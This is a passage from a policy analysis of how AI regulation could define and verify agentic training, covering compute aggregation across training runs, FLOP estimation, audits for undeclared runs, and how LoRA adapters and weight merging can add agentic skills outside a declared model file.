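A developer could naturally call the single-turn stage "reasoning reinforcement learning", but a declaration reading "reinforcement learning on software repair, scored by tests" would describe this stage and the forty-step version equally well. The equipment wouldn't distinguish them either, because Yang and colleagues built infrastructure that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. A regulator also couldn't rely on tests to identify software agents, since an earlier system, SWE-RL, scored each repair by its textual similarity to the correct one.

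### Does reasoning training produce agents by itself?

If single-turn reasoning training reliably produced capable agents, a developer could skip agentic training, and a rule based on stage names would have no agentic stage to identify. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers actively debate how far the benefits of reinforcement learning extend beyond the tasks used in training.

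The most detailed evidence for transfer comes from *Kimi-Dev*. Yang and colleagues took four versions of their model, from the base model to the one that had finished single-turn reinforcement learning, and trained each on varying numbers of agent episodes. The final version needed about 100 episodes to match the base model trained on all 5,016. It also kept solving more problems beyond 70 turns, while the base model's gains tailed off at around 50.

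Most of this apparent transfer came from training before the reinforcement learning. A version that had been through only mid-training caught up after about 200 agent episodes. The version from just before reinforcement learning performed much like the final one in most comparisons, and did better when neither had seen any agent episodes. The researchers suggest that the final version had become too used to the single-turn format. The mid-training data also included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interaction, repeated four times, so even the mid-trained model had some agentic training.

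Other evidence of transfer also comes from models that had some agentic training. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on mathematics and games, but not on the simulated shop or household, did better in both than models from the three other training setups. Games involve many turns, so this is partly transfer from one kind of agent task to another. Beam's improvement at browsing is also partly transfer between agent tasks, because its training by then included software engineering.

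By contrast, Yandex, the Russian technology company, reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that reasoning examples alone were not enough for strong agentic performance. Adding tool interactions during pre-training improved the results of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *M2A* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models specialized in mathematics gained little at agent planning, and that reasoning and tool use could interfere with each other when trained together.

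One explanation is that agents need skills that a mathematics problem doesn't exercise. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes most of the gains from agentic training to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to better individual steps. A model that answers in one turn gets no reply, so it can't practice this kind of recovery. However, multi-turn data doesn't guarantee these skills. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), multi-turn training did not improve small models' multi-turn tool use, and single-turn training roughly preserved it.

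Reasoning training can also make a model worse at using tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, without tools, made models more prone to tool hallucination, such as calling tools that don't exist.

Conversely, agentic training barely changes reasoning scores. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model solved 84 mathematics problems both before and after tool-use training, gaining three and losing three. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained only on household tasks kept or slightly improved its scores on mathematics and science. An inspector therefore could not detect an undeclared agentic stage from changes in a model's reasoning scores.

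The experiments suggest that reasoning training makes an agent easier to produce but is seldom enough to produce a good one. Most of them used models much smaller than today's largest, so the results could be different for the largest models. If they aren't, there would usually still be a separate stage of agentic training for a rule based on training stages to cover, but that stage may use as few as 100 recorded episodes.

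### Three ways to word a definition

A legislator could define agentic training by its algorithm, by what happens in the training episodes, or by the developer's purpose. Simple versions might read:

1. **Algorithm:** any stage that uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO or GRPO.
2. **Episode:** any stage that learns from attempts in which the model acts over several turns, uses tools and changes an external state.
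3. **Purpose:** any stage intended to make the model better at acting on its own.

| Training | Algorithm | Episode | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization on agent episodes | Missed, unless DPO counts | Covered | Covered |
| Reasoning with a search engine | Covered | Missed, since searching changes nothing | Probably missed |
| Reasoning with a code interpreter | Covered | Depends on whether a sandbox counts | Probably missed |
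| Single-turn software repair | Covered | Missed | Depends on the developer |
| Tool use in a simulated environment | Covered | Depends on whether a simulation counts | Covered |
| Mathematics without tools | Covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Chatbot trained with PPO on human preferences | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The algorithm wording covers harmless training, as the last two rows show, but misses some of the clearest agent training. Adding DPO to the list would fix this, but the list would then also cover most of the preference optimization that makes chatbots polite. A closed list would also soon be out of date. For example, a list of only PPO and GRPO would miss the simpler, related algorithm that Yang and colleagues used.

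The episode wording handles preference optimization best because it doesn't depend on the algorithm, but each of its conditions can cause problems. "Several turns" is ambiguous, since *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers use "multi-turn" even for a single query answered with tools. The condition on external state is a bigger problem. In *CM2* (2026), a language model simulates the tools, so nothing real changes, yet an 8-billion-weight model trained this way scored 8 to 12 points higher on three tests of tool use than a version trained on examples. A better wording would drop the condition on external state and count a turn whenever the model receives a reply, real or simulated, and then continues. It would cover every case in the table that involves tools, leaving out only single-turn repair.

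It should also not require a reward for the whole task. The definition suggested earlier requires the reward to depend on the outcome of several actions, so it would arguably miss *PivotRL*, which trains agents by scoring individual turns. Even the improved wording would miss training on copied agent transcripts, because the model being trained takes no actions, so the form would need a separate question about such data.

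Unlike the episode wording, the purpose wording could cover single-turn software repair. Yang and colleagues say they regard this training as a way to build skills for later agents. But another company could run identical training to sell a bug-fixing tool, truthfully deny any such purpose, and end up with the same weights. The wording can also cover too much. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* adds mathematics problems to its training on the grounds that strong reasoning is essential for agents, so even ordinary mathematics could count as agentic training when the developer has agents in mind.

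### The objection that ordinary chatbots would count

The improved episode wording would cover a chatbot trained to search the web before answering or to run a short calculation. Developers would object that millions of people already use such products as tools, and that a rule treating these products as agents would ban ordinary software. Regulators might then read the definition so narrowly that it no longer covered anything. Requiring a minimum number of turns wouldn't solve the problem, because the shopping episodes used by Song and colleagues average under five turns, and a chatbot researching a hard question could easily take more.

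The main reply is that a declaration only has to describe a stage, and regulators can decide later which products to restrict. The form could replace a yes-or-no box for "agentic" with questions about the maximum number of turns in each stage, the tools available, whether those tools could change anything outside the conversation, and what earned the reward. A developer has to settle these points to run the training, so reporting them would take little extra work. The chatbot's entry would show a few searches that change nothing, while the restaurant-booking model's entry would show clicks on a live site that complete real transactions. A regulator could then easily restrict the booking model without restricting the chatbot.

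This reply works for disclosure, but a tool-only rule still has to draw a line, and a model that has learned to plan long searches may need little more training to make bookings. An exemption for read-only tools therefore works only if the skills learned with them transfer weakly to tools that take actions. If transfer were strong, the regulator would have to look at what the finished model can do, which is the argument for triggers based on measured ability.

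## Dividing training across several runs

Developers can split agentic training across several runs. They save a model's weights at the end of one run and start the next from the saved copy, so whatever the model learned earlier carries over. If a declaration lists each run separately, a reader who sees only the entries above a certain size can't tell how much the model has learned overall.

Suppose Norwell's certifier required an entry for any run that used more than 1% of the pre-training compute, a threshold of 4 × 10²³ FLOP for Norwell. The reinforcement learning on office software used 10²⁴ FLOP, so as a single run it would need an entry. Norwell might instead split it into ten monthly updates of 10²³ FLOP each, perhaps because customers like regular improvements. None of the ten would need an entry, though the final model could be about as good at office work. An aggregation rule would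 close this gap by counting the separate runs as one and applying the 1% threshold to their total compute. Laws against splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit use the same idea.

Continuous and multi-stage training are also making the concept of a single run ambiguous, as Erben and colleagues note. If a developer stops training on Friday, changes the mix of tasks and restarts on Monday, its engineers could reasonably call that one run or two. Under a rule that adds runs together, the result is the same either way.

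### Adding up a lineage

To add runs together, a regulator has to decide which ones belong to the same model. The natural unit is the lineage, the full chain of weights, training stages, adapters and merges that led to the model in use. The runs in Norwell's lineage add up as follows.

| Run | FLOP in this run | Lineage total so far | Agentic total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4.00 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
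| Reasoning reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4.20 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| Contractor's tool-use training | 5 × 10²³ | 4.25 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning after certification | 1 × 10²⁴ | 4.35 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Learning from live use | 2 × 10²³ | 4.37 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an aggregation rule of this kind to help companies work out whether they have passed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Under the rule, all development by the provider or on its behalf, from the start of the large pre-training run, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after the model goes on sale. A separate threshold, one-third of the original compute, applies to other companies that modify the model. On this reading, Norwell's total would include the contractor's work and the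 training after certification.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. The Act's preamble also describes cumulative compute as covering activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release doesn't count. The European Commission evidently thinks it does, since it tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

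California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer toward its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The reference to the developer raises the same question about contractors as Norwell's form. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, read an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Under that reading, a developer could have fine-tuned a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP using another 2 × 10²⁵ and stayed outside the bill, despite a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

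A lineage can also branch into several models. If Norwell built a translation model from the same pre-trained weights, the pre-training should count in full for both products, because both are built on it. Regulators might not want to examine every branch, though. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that regulators may prefer to regulate developers or families of similar models.

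### Estimating the compute

Developers rarely have an exact FLOP count, so they estimate it in one of two ways. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the share of that peak the chips actually reached.

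The architecture-based method starts from the model. For a standard large language model, it is approximately:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

- P is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens the model trained on.

Suppose Norwell's model has 400 billion weights and was pre-trained on 16.7 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³), or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware-based method gives the same figure if Norwell used 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 72 days at 40% of peak. For a lineage, the developer repeats the calculation for each run and adds the results.

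Real estimates agree less closely. In 23 pairs of estimates that Erben and colleagues examined, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and averaging them, but the study's main text specifies a geometric mean and its annex a harmonic mean. If Norwell's estimates were 4 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵, the choice of mean would change the result by 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the compute used in the contractor's entire stage.

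The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for judging whether a model is well above or well below a threshold, but it is far too loose for detecting a small training stage that someone left out.

### What counts toward the total

Erben and colleagues, who recommend inclusive counting, offer a test for doubtful cases. A technique's computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This settles most of the doubt about reinforcement learning, since the model trains on its own attempts, which depend on its current state. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move during self-play took about 500 times as much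 computation as training on that move, so counting only weight updates would have missed nearly all of the compute.

Casper and colleagues would go further and count everything a developer spends on a project. The three approaches compare as follows.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the final weights | Counted | Counted | Counted |
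| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not counted if reusable for other models | Counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted if they only taught the staff something | Not counted | Counted |
| Training a separate teacher model | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
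| Training only to reduce risks to society | Counted | Counted | Exempt, with a justification that auditors can check |

Casper and colleagues leave other developers' open models out of the training total, partly because reliable figures for them are often impossible to find. Without an exception, a company could publish its own half-finished model and build on it without counting the earlier training, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. They also treat several legal entities in formal partnership as one developer.

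Their most useful proposal for a tool-only rule is that developers file an itemized report, explaining each estimate and exemption, that auditors can check. They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute. Agentic training can be expensive in ways that FLOP counts don't capture, because people have to design tasks and build environments. A cost entry might draw attention to a contractor's invoice even if the associated compute looked trivial.

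### Capability that the count misses

A model can become more capable in ways its compute total doesn't reflect, even when the total includes every run. Pistillo and Villalobos described four ways this can happen, writing around the end of 2024 about the AI Act, SB 1047 and a Biden executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix |
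|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training of an existing model | Not estimated; the executive order didn't say whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or in total |
| Model reuse: a new model learns from an existing one | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Model expansion: adding untrained weights to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Cut the threshold to a half or a fifth |
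| Extra inference: using more computation to answer each request | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it |

The Commission's guidelines, published later, address part of this. They count the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, which covers the first stage of model expansion. They also count the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

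The 15% rule for fine-tuning comes from research on how prediction errors shrink as compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that 14.4% more compute cuts the error by about 2%, the smallest improvement that can be reliably distinguished from noise, and round up to 15%. They want to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, since the Hugging Face model library alone had more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But the rule would also exempt Norwell's four later stages, even counted together, because they total 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over 9% of pre-training. The threshold is based on broad improvements in predicting text, and agentic training can teach a narrower set of skills with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos's charts show large gains on some tests from fine-tuning that used under 10% of the original compute.

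Their proposal for teacher models adapts better to a tool-only rule. A new model that learned from an agent may have picked up some of the agent's skills, however little compute its own training used. A form could require developers to name every teacher model and state whether it had agentic training.

Extra inference is harder to cover with declarations because it can improve results without changing the weights. Running a model in an agent loop, for example, uses more computation on each request. A training declaration has no natural place for this, so a rule would have to cover it by limiting how customers may use the product.

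### Why a perfect total still misses agency

Even an exact total wouldn't distinguish Norwell from a competitor with the same pre-training that used the other 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train only on mathematics.

Tolerances that make sense for measuring size make this worse. A 30% margin on Norwell's total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times its agentic training. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, which would cover all of Norwell's post-training. Counting compute from the whole project doesn't help either. If Norwell had used as much compute on failed experiments as on the final model, the project-wide total that Casper and colleagues favor would double, and the agentic share would fall from 3.9% to under 2%.

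The compute involved can be far smaller than in Norwell's case. Erben and colleagues estimate that preference optimization for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, but it raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Training agentic skills can take even less. Yang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model needed about 100 recorded episodes. If each were 50,000 tokens long (an assumption for illustration), one pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one part in 20 million of Norwell's total.

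Compute thresholds can still pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models reasonably well, which is the purpose Erben and colleagues recommend them for. They also recognize that small stages can matter, and would let the authority demand detailed figures for any technique it considers risky. A tool-only rule could normally require such figures for agentic training, with a separate entry for every stage and no minimum size. Norwell would then have to report its 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of agentic training as a separate subtotal.

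### Checking that no run is missing

A regulator with an itemized lineage still needs a reason to believe it is complete. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from checking whether a declared run used the stated amount of compute.

For declared runs, they suggest comparing the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with electricity use. A discrepancy of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. Cloud companies could also supply their own records of the chips, hours and network traffic a customer used. These checks would all support Norwell's two declared figures, which are correct.

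The study suggests finding undeclared runs by requiring cloud companies to identify customers that rent large amounts of computing, keeping a map of large clusters, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These methods work best for finding a hidden pre-training run, which needs thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. The contractor's stage is much smaller. At 10% of peak speed, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, 1,000 of the contractor's chips could finish it in 58 days.

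Cloud records have limits even for larger runs. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer might divide its work among several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it. A regulator would then have to combine the companies' reports and know which customers have the same owner. An EU regulator would also need foreign cooperation, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Some AI developers also belong to the same corporate group as their cloud provider.

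Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a more direct way to prove a negative, called compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it, for instance by re-running some of the work. The data center can then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. This is difficult because a small violation needs few chip-hours. A data center with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and the contractor's stage would use 1.4 million, or 0.8%. To rule it out, the registry would have to account reliably for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours.

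Reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP because it uses chips less efficiently. With pre-training at 40% of peak and every later stage at 10%, Norwell's three undeclared stages would take up 12% of the lineage's chip-hours but only 4% of its FLOP. An auditor who checked Norwell's own records on the day of certification would still find that they matched its declaration, because the contractor kept separate records of one stage and the other two had not started.

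Scher and Thiergart also discuss restricting the connections between chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but couldn't train a large model together. The line between answering and training is less clear in reinforcement learning, because generating attempts is much the same kind of computation as answering users.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the long run in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use outside devices that monitor network traffic or power, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. The technical layers need substantial research before they would be hard to evade. The paper covers only activity involving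 thousands of chips for several months, and the contractor's stage would probably fall below that scale. A national regulator has some advantages over rival states checking on each other, because it can inspect buildings and question employees under its own laws.

Whistleblowers may be less help with incomplete declarations than with false ones. An engineer who knows that the company halved a declared figure has a violation to report, whereas one who worked on Norwell's office software training may see nothing wrong, since the form never covered it. Interviews could work better because an inspector can ask what other training the model has had. Requiring the developer to sign a statement that no other training contributed to the product would help too. If Norwell signed it without declaring the contractor's training, its declaration would be false, and the ordinary penalties for lying would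 apply.

The regulator can also ask Norwell to prove only that no undeclared training shaped the model it sells, rather than that it did no other training anywhere. Each entry in the declaration could include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, for the weights at the start and end of the run. An inspector could then check that each run started from the weights the previous one produced and that the final weights match the product. A missing run would show up as a mismatch. Re-running a sample of the training steps could confirm that each run produced the weights claimed, although Baker and colleagues list detecting data designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem.

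The chain covers only the files the inspector knows about. On the day of certification, Norwell's main weights would pass because the contractor's training is in a separate adapter.

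## Combining separately trained adapters and merged weights

A chain of fingerprints traces the origin of one weight file, but a product may load several files, or one file calculated from several others. Developers can load an adapter alongside a model's main weights, or merge whole models by doing arithmetic on their weights. Either way, the product can gain a skill that did not come from any training run in its main file's history.

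### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through each layer. The standard kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original matrix alone and adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

- W₀ is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and W is the matrix the model actually uses.
- A and B are two much smaller matrices, and training changes only these.
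- The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. The developer chooses it.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original matrix. An adapter for a whole model can be an even smaller fraction of its size. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines, an AI company that specializes in fine-tuning, calculates that a rank-1 adapter for every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion.

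Adapter training also uses less computation. For a square matrix with N rows, full training takes about 3N² operations per token: N² to run the model, N² to pass the error signal back through it, and N² to work out how to change the matrix. An adapter of rank r avoids the last N² and adds 6Nr for its own small matrices, for a total of about two-thirds as many operations. The same training therefore produces a smaller FLOP figure when done through an adapter. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas adapter training needs only slightly more than running it. An inspector looking for training clusters could easily mistake adapter training for ordinary use of the model.

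A developer can ship the finished adapter as a separate file or calculate W₀ + BA once and save the result as the new main weights. The merged model behaves the same way, but the adapter no longer exists as a separate object.

### Can an adapter hold what reinforcement learning teaches?

A regulator would have reason to count even small adapters, because they can match full training on some reinforcement learning tasks. Thinking Machines compared full training with adapters of different ranks, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On two sets of problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak score with an adapter as with full training, even at rank 1. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave almost identical learning curves for the two methods.

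Thinking Machines' explanation is that reinforcement learning provides very little information. If each attempt earns a single reward of right or wrong, the model learns roughly one bit from it, however long the attempt was. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives about 320,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter had nearly ten times that many parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on about 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result, though the company has not tried.

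All these experiments used mathematics, but the argument should carry over to agentic training because it doesn't depend on the subject, and an agent that works for forty steps often gets only one reward at the end. Methods that score every turn would provide more information and might need a larger adapter. The company also found that an adapter falls behind when the training data exceeds its capacity, or when the developer applies it only to a model's attention layers, which hold a minority of the weights.

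*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* is more skeptical, finding that adapter training introduces new dominant patterns in the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning does not produce. These patterns make the model forget some of what it knew, and the researchers expect the forgetting to worsen with repeated fine-tuning. They also confirm an earlier finding that adapters cause less forgetting overall than full training. The two works disagree mainly about side effects on a model's other abilities, so a regulator worried about a new agentic skill has little reason to treat an adapter as weaker evidence of that skill than a full training run.

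### Merging models by arithmetic

Merging usually starts with several models that different teams, or the same team, trained from one base model. In task arithmetic, the simplest method, the developer subtracts the base weights from each trained model's weights and adds the differences back in chosen proportions:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

- θ₀ is the full set of base weights.
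- θ_k is the set of weights of trained model k.
- λ_k is the proportion in which the developer adds that model's changes.

Imagine a model with only two weights. The numbers in brackets show the change from the base.

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Trained on coding | 1.4 (+0.4) | 2.1 (+0.1) |
| Trained on tool use | 0.8 (−0.2) | 2.5 (+0.5) |
| Merged, both λ = 1 | 1.2 (+0.2) | 2.6 (+0.6) |
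| Merged, both λ = 0.5 | 1.1 (+0.1) | 2.3 (+0.3) |

The first weight shows interference because coding needs it higher and tool use needs it lower, so neither model keeps the value it learned. The plain average in the bottom row also shrinks the tool-use model's change to the second weight from 0.5 to 0.3, although no other change opposed it.

Several variants try to limit this damage. TIES discards each model's smallest changes. Where the remaining changes to a weight go in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the direction with the greater total. If it kept only the larger change from each model above, the merged weights would be 1.4 and 2.5. DARE discards changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate, so if it drops half of them, it doubles the others. Evolutionary merging automates the choice of proportions. Software produces many merged models, tests them, and makes new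 variations on the best until the score stops improving. If the test is an agent task, this search selects for agentic skill without any step that most engineers would call training.

### Which skills survive a merge

In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) tested whether reasoning ability can be transferred between models this way. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5, one trained on school mathematics by imitation and the other trained on the same problems with GRPO. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's and added the difference to the standard instruction-following Qwen2.5, a calculation that took seconds. The table gives scores in percent.

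| Test | 1.5 billion weights: before | After | 7 billion weights: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 38.1 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed logic puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

The paper's headline gains are larger because the modified models were also told to think step by step, while the unmodified models were not. Each score comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. Subtracting the difference from the smaller model cut its GSM8K score to 33.4%, which is the best evidence that the difference encodes reasoning.

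Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, tested skills closer to those a tool-only rule would restrict. They merged three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning: one for coding, one for calling tools and one for working through long documents. The table shows the average of the four tests they ran for each skill.

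| Model | Coding | Tool use | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Specialist in that skill | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| Merged with DARE and task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Merged with the group's own method | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

Plain task arithmetic lost about two-thirds of the tool specialist's improvement over the base model. Yuan and colleagues call the cause signal dilution, the shrinking that affected the second weight in the two-weight example. Between 40% and 48% of the weights that the tool and document specialists each changed were unchanged in the other two specialists. Averaging divides those changes by three for no benefit, since they barely affect other skills. Their method keeps these changes at slightly more than full strength and averages only the changes that overlap. The merged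 model then beat each specialist at its own skill. However, the tool tests check whether a model writes the right calls, not whether it can finish a long task.

Longer tasks expose more failures in merged models. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, merged three specialist versions of Qwen3-8B, trained on recorded multi-turn episodes of customer service, office work, and shopping and operating-system tasks. Existing merging methods scored 5% to 42% below what a user would get by picking the best specialist for each test. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, the specialist scored 43.8, Qwen3-8B before this training scored 32.0, and a plain average of the three specialists scored 19.1. The same average beat the specialist at office work, 49.8 to 37.5. Feng and colleagues think that a small error in, say, the format of a tool call can cause repeated failures over many turns. Their own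 method copies selected neurons from the specialists into a merged model. It raises the average score across tests to 44.6, just above the 44.2 from picking the best specialist each time, but still scores only 28.5 on τ-bench.

Developers have also merged larger models. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent with 230 billion weights in total that operates websites, desktop programs and games. Its developers ran separate reinforcement learning for each domain because a joint run would have been unstable and too expensive. They then took a weighted average of the resulting models, which they say performs almost as well as the best specialist in each domain. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-weight model for business use. Cohere first merged six experts trained by imitation, then six trained with reinforcement learning. The experts covered code, safety,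 document retrieval, mathematics, languages and long texts. Cohere calls the finished model "agent-optimised", but none of the six expert names mentions agents. These are the developers' own accounts, but they suggest that merging also works at sizes far above 7 billion weights, the largest that Yuan and colleagues tested.

All of these merges combine models with the same base. Zbeeb and colleagues say a transfer requires models with the same layer structure and token vocabulary, ideally from the same family of pre-trained weights. They don't expect a difference taken from a Llama model to work reliably in a Qwen model. Because this limits what a developer can combine, an inspector can start with other models from the same family as the likely sources for a merge.

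### A declaration attached to one file

Suppose Norwell's declaration covers its main weights and identifies the file by its fingerprint. The company could then use that file in several ways.

| What Norwell deploys | Does the main file still match? | What the declaration omits |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights, with the contractor's adapter in a separate file | Yes | The adapter's agentic training |
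| Main weights with the adapter already added in | No | The same training |
| Main weights merged with another company's tool-use model | No | The other company's training, which Norwell may know little about |
| Main weights and a dozen adapters, with software choosing one for each request | Yes | The training of every adapter, and which one was in use |

Merging an adapter into the main weights alters the certified file, so an inspector would at least know to ask what had happened. Loading the adapter separately gives the customer the same agent but leaves that file untouched, so the change is harder to detect.

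The last row describes ordinary engineering. Thinking Machines notes that one server can hold many adapters in memory and use them at the same time. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) gives an agent a set of adapters as tools and instructs it to consult different ones for different parts of a question. No single weight file describes such a system, and the adapters it uses can change between two questions from the same customer.

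Merging can also go unreported because of how a question is worded. If the certifier asks Norwell to report any further training of the certified model, Norwell could merge in a tool-use model and truthfully answer "none", because nobody ran a training algorithm. Even when Feng and colleagues used 1,240 recorded agent episodes to decide which neurons to copy, they only observed which neurons were active. A form that asks about any step that changed the weights would cover merging, but one that asks about training runs or compute probably would not.

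### How the JRC study would count a merged model

Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), also give rules for counting the cumulative compute of combined models. They note that merging parallel branches of training is standard practice at some developers, and they don't want a rule to discourage merging by counting far more compute than the capability gain justifies.

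| Way of combining models | Compute that counts |
|---|---|
| Merging specialists with the same base | The base once, plus the compute each specialist added |
| Averaging saved copies from a single run | Only the compute added between copies, so the total is that of an ordinary run |
| Using existing models as parts of a new one | The largest of them, not the sum |
| Running several separate models and choosing between their answers | No combined total |

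If Norwell merged a browser specialist and an office specialist, both trained from its certified weights, the first rule would count 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the shared base plus 5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ for the two specialists, a total of 4.35 × 10²⁵. Adding up each specialist's full history would give 8.55 × 10²⁵, because it would count the base twice.

The third rule is the most generous: ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each and merged into one would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. The study acknowledges that a developer could hide compute by merging one large model with many slightly smaller ones. It finds no evidence that this is common and suggests revisiting the rule if that changes.

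A separately loaded adapter falls between the first and last rows. It does the same job as a merged specialist, but a developer could argue that their compute should not be added together because the files remain separate. Counting the contractor's adapter would change Norwell's total by only about 1%.

### Declaring every component

The alternative is to attach the declaration to the system as customers use it. The developer would list every weight file the system can load, including files it loads only for some requests. Each entry would need:

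- the file's fingerprint, and the base model it was made for;
- who trained it, and each training stage, with the details on turns, tools and rewards suggested earlier;
- for a merged file, the files that went into it, the method and the proportions;
- the conditions under which the system loads it.

Norwell's form would then have a line for the contractor's adapter whether or not the company had merged it into the main weights. The serving software could also load only files whose fingerprints are on the list, so a new adapter would require a new entry.

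Merges are much easier to check than training. An inspector who has the source files and the proportions can repeat the arithmetic and see whether the result matches the deployed file, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to re-run a training stage. The developer has to keep the source files and, for merges that use DARE, the seed for its random choices. *BACAM* (2026) studies agents that absorb new specialists one at a time without retaining the earlier ones. If a developer worked that way, an inspector would have nothing to check unless the developer saved copies at each merge.

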